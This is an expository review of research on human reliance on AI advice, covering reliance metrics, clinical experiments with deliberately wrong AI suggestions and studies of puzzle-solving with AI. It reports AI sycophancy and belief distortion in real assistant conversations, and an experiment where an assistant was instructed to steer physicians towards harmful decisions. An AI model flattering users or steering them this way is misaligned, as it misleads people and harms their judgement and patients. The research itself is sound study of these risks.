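The doctor in the example does better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the doctor should rely on the AI more. Yet the doctor accepted 16 of its 20 errors, which suggests relying on it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces this kind of contradiction because it mixes up two problems: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

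They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. For the doctor, this is 20 out of 30. They then compare the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same first answers, advice and evidence, and has to choose between the person's answer and the AI's each time. The comparison uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. In the example it is 80%.
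- The *benchmark* is what the rational decision-maker would achieve. If the evidence on each X-ray shows who is right, this is 90%, because only the ten shared mistakes remain.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best possible score for someone with the same reliance level as the doctor. The rational decision-maker would also switch 20 times, so this is 90% too.
- The doctor's actual score is 78%.

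*Reliance loss*, the gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, is zero here. *Discrimination loss*, the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the actual score, is 12 percentage points. By this account the doctor doesn't overrely, because they switch exactly as often as they should, but they switch on the wrong X-rays. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, to put different experiments on one scale.

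A colleague with the same first answers who accepted everything the AI recommended would score 80%. Nobody who switched on all 30 disputed X-rays could do better, so the colleague's entire 10-point shortfall would be reliance loss. Advice to rely on the AI less might help the colleague but not the doctor, who needs a way to tell which of the AI's judgements to doubt.

Schoeffer and colleagues would instead classify the doctor as over-reliant. They suggest that people over-rely when they follow a larger share of the AI's advice than is correct, and the doctor followed 90% of the advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The two measures differ on the ten shared mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues count these as advice the doctor should have overridden, while Guo and colleagues leave them out because they count only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

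Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their performance, and Bansal and others suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from failing to distinguish good advice from bad. In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the study had almost no chance of finding that people and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

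The weakest part of the framework is the benchmark. A score of 90% is possible only if something about each X-ray reveals whether the doctor or the AI is right. If nothing does, the best policy is to accept all of the AI's judgements, and nobody can expect to beat 80%. Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark by treating their data as if each case had a knowable answer, which overstates what people could have worked out. They also estimated it more cautiously by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

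A simpler way to check whether the doctor could tell when to switch is to compare the doctor's result with random switching. Switching on a random 20 of the 30 disputed X-rays would give an average final accuracy of 76.7%. The doctor's choices about when to switch therefore added little more than one correct answer per 100 X-rays.

### Influence beyond agreement

Professionals often know the answer before they see any advice, so when they agree with an AI, its advice may have had little influence. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, tried to separate the AI's influence from clinicians' own initial judgment, using four medical studies with about 15,000 decisions. They report 330 clinicians, though the groups they describe add up to 314. In all four studies, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then gave a final answer.

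Their *influence index* is the chance-corrected agreement between the clinicians' final answers and the AI's, minus the same figure for their first answers. It is zero if the clinicians agree with the AI as much after seeing its advice as before. Like the switch fraction, it measures how far people moved towards the AI's answers, whether or not those answers were right.

Two of the studies show why it is useful to measure influence as well as agreement. Twelve radiologists looking for knee lesions on MRI scans ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases, and seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays agreed with it in 72%. But the influence index was 0.27 for the orthopaedists and roughly zero for the radiologists, who changed their answers in only 6% of cases. The radiologists often ignored correct advice, which could not be seen from the agreement figures. The odds that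 they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were nearly seven times the odds that they switched to the right one.

The evidence for this contrast is limited, because the seven orthopaedists read only 12 images each, making 84 decisions in total. The MRI results also show small positive values for every group of radiologists, between 0.03 and 0.18, which suggests that the AI had little influence rather than none. One study of endoscopy videos supplied 12,000 of the decisions, so the pooled results mostly reflect that study.

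Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which seems less convincing. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident after seeing the advice. A radiologist who was already certain of the right answer can't become more confident, and so gets no credit. The radiologists' low score of 0.28 may partly reflect this rule.

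They object in turn that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. This is true of the reliance level alone, but discrimination loss does measure the performance lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

### What the measures miss

Nearly all of these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong, but a language model's output can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. Suppose an assistant summarises a patient's record in 20 statements, one of which gets an allergy wrong, and a doctor signs the summary without reading it. If researchers score the summary as a whole, they record that the doctor accepted a wrong output and ignore the 19 correct statements. If they score each statement, they record that the doctor was right 95% of the time, and the score doesn't reflect that the one mistake could kill someone. A two-step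 design doesn't fit well either, because the doctor would have to write a summary before seeing the assistant's, which is the work the assistant is used to avoid.

Some questions have no agreed answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even though the advice was inconsistent. Researchers can still measure influence on such questions, for example by giving two groups opposite advice and comparing how far their answers differ. But they can't call that influence overreliance without another standard for what a person should have done, such as considering alternatives.

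Another gap, according to Raees and Papangelis, is that research mostly measures reliance in one-off interactions, although people may change how they use a system as they get to know it or as the system itself changes. An hour-long experiment can't show whether someone who checks every answer in the first week still does so in the sixth month.

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers longer periods but is much cruder. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and overreliance remained a sustained share of all reported incidents. The database includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many uses of AI they came from. Other researchers have used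 classifiers to search real conversations with assistants for signs of overreliance. They know how many conversations they searched, but usually don't know the correct answers to the users' questions.

None of the reliance scores measures whether a person could resume the task without the system. Raees and Papangelis note that studies rarely measure deskilling, and the X-ray example shows how easily it could go unnoticed. Suppose that after a year the doctor's unaided accuracy has fallen from 70% to 55%. The doctor and the AI are now both right about 50 X-rays, only the doctor is right about 5, only the AI about 30, and neither about 15. If the doctor switches to the AI's answer on 21 of the 30 and keeps the right answer on 2 of the 5, RAIR is still 0.70 and RSR is still 0.40. Final accuracy has fallen by only 5 points, to 73%, because the AI's advice makes up for most of the doctor's lost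 accuracy.

A two-step study that ran for a year could in principle detect the decline, because the doctor's first answers would show it. But the study would also make the doctor read every X-ray alone before seeing the advice, which provides the practice that ordinary use of the system takes away. A better test would let people use the system as they normally do, then remove it for a while and compare their unaided work with their work before they had it.

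## How wrong advice changes doctors' decisions

Medicine is a good field for studying overreliance because a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether the clinician or the software was right. Researchers have tested clinicians with several kinds of aid, from software that marks part of an image to language models that suggest a diagnosis. In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when the advice would be wrong.

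### Software that marks suspicious areas

In breast cancer screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that might be abnormal, to help keep readers from overlooking them. The readers still judge what each marked area is.

A British trial had 50 readers examine 180 cases both with and without a CAD program called R2 ImageChecker. On average, the software did not significantly change the share of cancers they recalled or the share of healthy women they recalled unnecessarily. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore gave 20 of the same readers 60 new cases.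 Thirty were cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark correctly. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers.

The cases might simply have been hard, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine them without the software, and this group recalled 68% of the cancers. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each kind of case.

| Case | With the software | Without it |
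|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no marks at all. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Even excluding those six, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, while readers without it recalled 54%.

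The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers and slightly better on healthy women, so its members may just have been less inclined to recall anyone. That could explain some of the difference, but is less likely to explain all of it, because the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones.

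Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. This can be sensible. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software puts no marks on one of these ten cases and on a quarter of the healthy ones. Only about one in 250 unmarked cases is a cancer, compared with one in 100 overall. In the experiment, however, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers knew from the earlier trial that the software was sensitive, and nobody told them that it would do worse this time. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

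The readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues consider the first explanation likely in at least some cases and say they can't rule out the second. If the second is right, readers were using the software to interpret what they saw, which its designers never intended.

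The original trial's average also seems to mask effects in opposite directions. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data by the difficulty of each cancer and the ability of each reader. Using the unaided readings, they measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and a reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled.

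The software raised the 44 less able readers' chance of recalling one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct recalls in 1,980 readings. It lowered the six most able readers' chance of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer correct recalls in 90 readings.

The second result is fragile because it rests on six people and the researchers set the cutoffs after seeing the data. People who score unusually well once also tend to score less well the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains their finding, because readers' ability scores weren't significantly related to the share of cancers they recalled. But the relation came close to significance (*p* = 0.08), so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

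### Software that suggests an answer

Newer systems propose a conclusion instead of only marking an area. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

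When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. Only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that publishes the journal.

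The radiologists never worked without a suggestion, so these falls combine the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right unaided, for example, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by about 20. The experiment can't determine the actual size of each effect.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers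 it stayed at 19.

An older experiment compared good and bad advice with no advice. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with an AI's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The predictions came either from a standard model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

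Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions. Explaining the biased predictions didn't prevent the drop. At these rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if clinicians saw biased predictions in about 28% of cases.

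### Advice from language models

The models in that experiment predicted three fixed diagnoses, whereas a language model can name any diagnosis and give an argument for it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language may make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of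 the six cases.

Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, though they didn't have to.

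Wrong advice therefore still affected physicians who had been trained, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may again be because correct recommendations helped the first group.

Wrong advice can also change what a doctor does without changing the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees assigned BI-RADS categories to breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong estimate of the patient's risk. When they chose the right category, they still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose a wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations, so scoring only the categories would have missed most of the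 influence.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether doctors who follow wrong advice learn from the results. The 223 participants, who said they were physicians, treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

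In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Participants gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled barely sensitive. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

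Participants' own choices made the labels look more accurate than they were. On these averages, a participant would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and see about 19 of the 30 recover. They would treat about 17 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients and see about 14 of the 30 recover. More patients recovered in the first group only because more of them had received the drug. To discover the mistake, the participant had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

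In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but participants' ratings averaged 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

The first of these ratings is partly understandable, because participants left only about six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a reliable comparison. The rating of 67.6 is also close to the 70% recovery rate, so some people may have reported how often treated patients got better instead of how much the drug helped. These explanations don't work for the other group, where the average participant treated 11 patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each recovered. Those results indicated that the drug was useless,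 but participants still rated it as moderately effective.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked participants how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5. People who gave higher ratings didn't follow the labels more closely, so stated trust again failed to predict reliance.

It is unclear how much of this was specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had no group that saw the same labels from another source, and they had found the same pattern in an earlier study of ordinary internet users that didn't describe the classification as AI-based. They also acknowledge that the participants may have been deferring sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the participants knew nothing else about the disease. That could explain why they gave the drug according to the labels. It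 is harder to justify their ratings this way, because they had seen 60 outcomes by then.

### Whether experience protects doctors

The theory of technology dominance predicts that people with less experience rely on an aid more. The mammography and aneurysm experiments both fit this, but they differ in how much protection experience gave. Very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, while the very experienced aneurysm readers didn't change the number of scans they rated as unremarkable. Both studies had small groups, and their tasks differed. It may be easier to dismiss a mark on a normal vessel than to choose between neighbouring categories on a scale.

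Other evidence fits less well with the idea that experience protects doctors from wrong advice. In the reanalysis of the British trial, wrong or missing marks seemed to hurt the most able readers more than the rest. Weaker readers may have been less affected because they missed many of the hard cancers anyway. Ability isn't the same as years of experience, but the two probably go together. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) also found no clear sign that experience protected 225 physicians whose AI assistant had instructions to steer them towards harmful decisions.

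Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of when AI support helps clinicians. They found that experienced clinicians may gain less from it than inexperienced ones, though the results were inconsistent. A smaller gain could reflect less room for improvement rather than resistance to the AI. A clinician who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points, even if they accept every correction.

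An aid can therefore help inexperienced doctors the most and also mislead them the most. If a hospital gave the aid only to senior staff, its doctors would follow fewer wrong recommendations, but the hospital would also lose much of the benefit.

### Good advice that doctors don't use

The experiments on wrong advice provide little evidence about whether an aid helps overall. The prescribing software that Lyell tested on medical students prevented many errors when its alerts were correct, and the standard model in the respiratory vignettes improved diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues found that AI support only sometimes improved decisions.

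Decision aids can fail to improve decisions because doctors don't use what the aids offer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either a language model plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

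Some of the physicians may have rejected correct advice, which would be underreliance. Others may never have got the right answer from the model, because they had to decide what to ask it. Training might help with the second problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work that suggests larger benefits when doctors have been trained in AI, or when the model has a defined place in their work.

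Alerts pose a different problem because doctors receive them without asking. Staff at UCSF saw so many warnings that they stopped heeding them. The mammography software also produced many alerts, averaging 2.06 marks per case in earlier evaluations that Alberdi and colleagues cite, or about 2,060 marks for every 1,000 women. Suppose ten of these women have cancer and the software correctly marks nine of the cancers, once in each of the two views of the breast. Eighteen marks are then correct, and readers have to dismiss the rest, more than 99% of the total, to avoid recalling healthy women.

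A high dismissal rate alone is therefore not evidence of underreliance. A reader who dismisses all 2,060 marks has almost the same dismissal rate as one who dismisses only the 2,042 false ones, but the first has also dismissed the correct marks on nine cancers. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to find out which alerts were right, which takes much more work than counting dismissals.

### Why both errors occur in the same hospital

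Suppose a hospital has one system that recommends treatments and is right 95% of the time, and another that warns of dangerous prescriptions and is right 5% of the time. A busy doctor learns to accept the first system's recommendations and dismiss the second's warnings. In 1,000 uses of each, the doctor will follow 50 wrong recommendations and ignore 50 correct warnings. By going by each system's usual record instead of examining the case, the doctor relies too much on the first system and too little on the second.

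Wanting to save time also leads doctors to accept recommendations and dismiss warnings, because accepting a recommendation finishes the task, whereas accepting a warning means reconsidering a prescription. In the checking rule, *c* is the time and effort it takes to look into either one. A hospital can reduce it by putting the relevant information next to the recommendation or warning.

Both errors can occur with the same program. Most of the mammography software's marks were false, so readers had good reason to discount them. But they also knew that it missed few cancers, so they could assume that an unmarked image was probably normal. A reader could therefore pay too little attention to a correct mark and rely too much on the absence of marks. If the software marked fewer healthy areas without missing more cancers, its marks would be more credible. But an unmarked image would also be more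 likely to be normal, which could tempt readers to search it less carefully.

Doctors' attitudes to AI also differ, and Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' existing attitudes influenced whether they accepted an AI's advice. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small mammography study, said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier detection software and might distrust AI as a result. Other doctors may follow advice they doubt because of the legal risk of disagreeing with AI, which Bettelheim describes. A hospital's average reliance rate would combine these groups, so it might look reasonable even if neither group was judging the advice well.

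### What vignettes can show

An experiment with prepared cases can show that wrong advice causes mistakes, because the researcher controls the advice. It is much harder to use such an experiment to estimate how many mistakes a decision aid will cause in a hospital.

One reason is that researchers include far more errors than a useful system would make. The suggestions in the later set of mammograms were wrong 30% of the time, and the altered recommendations in the ChatGPT trial were wrong 50% of the time. At the 30% error rate, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out to about 62%. If the suggestions had been wrong only 3% of the time and the radiologists had responded to them the same way, their accuracy would have been about 78%.

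Radiologists might follow an even larger share of wrong suggestions if these were rare, because people who notice frequent errors can become suspicious. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers adjust their behaviour to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the software to miss. They also cite a study in which readers' accuracy on test sets with many cancers correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic.

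The errors that researchers invent may also differ from the ones real systems make. Povyakalo and colleagues report signs that the mammography software tended to fail on the same cancers that readers found difficult. If a researcher puts wrong advice on an easy case, doctors have a better chance of catching it than of catching this software's errors.

The stakes are also lower in a vignette study than in practice, because a wrong answer harms no patient. In the maze experiments, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money, and concern for a real patient might likewise make doctors check more. But they may also have less time to check, and fear of a lawsuit could push them towards the AI's answer. We can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

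Doctors in practice can order another test, look up the patient's history or ask a colleague. In the drug experiments, they had only a label, a choice between treating and not treating, and the outcome. Further tests could reveal many errors that count as final in a vignette. A second opinion helps less if both people have seen the same advice. Readers missed 46% of the visible cancers that the software left unmarked when they worked without it, and 67% when they used it. If two readers made their mistakes independently, both would miss such a cancer about 21% of the time if neither used the software and 45% if both did. The true figures would probably be higher because some cancers are hard for everyone to spot, but these estimates illustrate why one of the two readers should work without the software.

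Evidence from ordinary care, outside the laboratory, shows that wrong advice from software can lead to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clotting. The clinicians caught errors more often than even the very experienced radiologists given wrong mammogram suggestions, though the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

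## Reliance on AI assistants for answers and personal decisions

The doctors in these experiments had trained for the work, and most of their cases had known answers. People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about almost anything, from logic puzzles to whether to leave a partner. Researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer to a puzzle. They usually have no correct answer to a question about leaving a partner, so they look at how much of the judgement people hand over and whether they come to regret it.

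### What makes an assistant easy to rely on

A language model's mistakes look much like its correct answers. It can invent a court case in the same format and tone it uses for a real one, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a brief citing six cases that didn't exist. They also cite Zhou and others, who found that readers take a plain statement, with no "perhaps" or "I think", as a confident one. Confident wording can therefore make readers think an error is less likely, which gives them less reason to check.

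In an experiment with medical questions, Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with a language model less often, and got more questions right, when it introduced its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Hedging helps people decide which answers to check only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that language models still can't express uncertainty reliably. A model that hedged every answer would also make people less likely to accept its correct ones.

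Assistants are also prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Suppose someone's opinions on a subject are right 60% of the time, and an assistant agrees with 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. An opinion that the assistant agrees with then has a 63% chance of being right, barely more than before. If the assistant agreed with only 20% of the wrong opinions, its agreement would raise the chance to 87%. A user who mistakes the first assistant for the second will become much too confident in the opinions it agrees with.

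*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and others on real conflicts between people. Participants who discussed their conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship and more willing to use the model again.

The evidence on human-like manner is more limited. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that empathy and follow-up questions make a model seem more competent and trustworthy, and that emotional attachment could increase reliance, but they say this link still needs research. In an earlier paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. A friendly manner might therefore do harm by making answers worse, even if it didn't make people more likely to accept them.

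An assistant's versatility can also lead people to overestimate what it can do. Someone who has seen it write a good essay may assume that it can also count the words. Ibrahim and colleagues cite several studies in which people had trouble predicting a model's performance on some tasks from its successes and failures on others. A person who uses a single-purpose aid every day can learn where it tends to fail, but this is harder with an assistant because people keep asking it new kinds of questions.

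### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people give part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the problem themselves.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

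The first experiment had 359 participants, 238 of them with access to the AI. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The table shows the share of puzzles that people got right, including those on which they had access to the AI but didn't use it.

| Group | No access to AI | AI right | AI wrong |
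|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the AI caused people to answer wrongly, because people got more than half of the puzzles wrong without it. Access to a wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 53% of puzzles on which people consulted it, their accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So for every 100 puzzles on which people consulted a wrong AI, they followed it on about 80, but would probably have got around 50 of those wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave count all 80 as surrender, though some of these people may have worked out the wrong answer of 10 cents themselves before seeing that the AI gave the same one.

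Access to the AI also improved average accuracy, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. If it had been right exactly half the time, people with access would have solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. On these figures, access helps whenever the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. Participants couldn't have known its error rate in advance, and an ordinary assistant would solve such puzzles far more often.

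The confidence of people with access to the AI is harder to justify. They were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without access. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of puzzles the AI got wrong increased.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

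The third experiment tested rewards and feedback. Some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the AI, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often.

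Much of this large apparent improvement in judging advice may come from people solving more puzzles themselves. With rewards and feedback, accuracy without the AI rose by about 22 points. Wrong AI answers then lowered accuracy by almost 19 points relative to working alone, compared with about 12 points in the group without rewards or feedback. The comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without the AI, but it gives no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers. Shaw and Nave tested rewards only together with feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more. The feedback could have taught people that the AI was often wrong, whereas the larger bonus in the maze experiments changed only what people stood to gain.

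Across all three experiments, people followed the AI on 73.2% of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong. People who reported more trust in AI did so more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did so less often. The link with trust is stronger than in most studies of decision aids described earlier. But participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so using the AI may have affected their ratings.

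### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how people use an AI assistant outside an experiment, analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first. It might also write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

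A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also summarised the behaviour in these conversations, and software grouped similar summaries so the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

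The rates below come from an account of the study that Anthropic published.

| Distortion of | Example of severe potential | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

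Mild potential was much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

With beliefs, the assistant usually went wrong by endorsing what the user already thought, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and less often by inventing false information. The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people were thinking or feeling. With value judgements, the assistant often passed verdicts on people in the user's life, such as calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic".

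The action cases come closest to delegating a decision. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were romantically interested in. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and specified when to send them ("wait 3-4 hours"). Users could have overridden any message by editing it, but they accepted the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one, over the course of 50 to 100 or more exchanges.

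Some users who sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives came back and said they regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs of actions that people regretted, or that otherwise went against their values, in 0.018% of conversations. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that people had adopted false beliefs, and these users mostly went on believing them. They found no such signs for value judgements.

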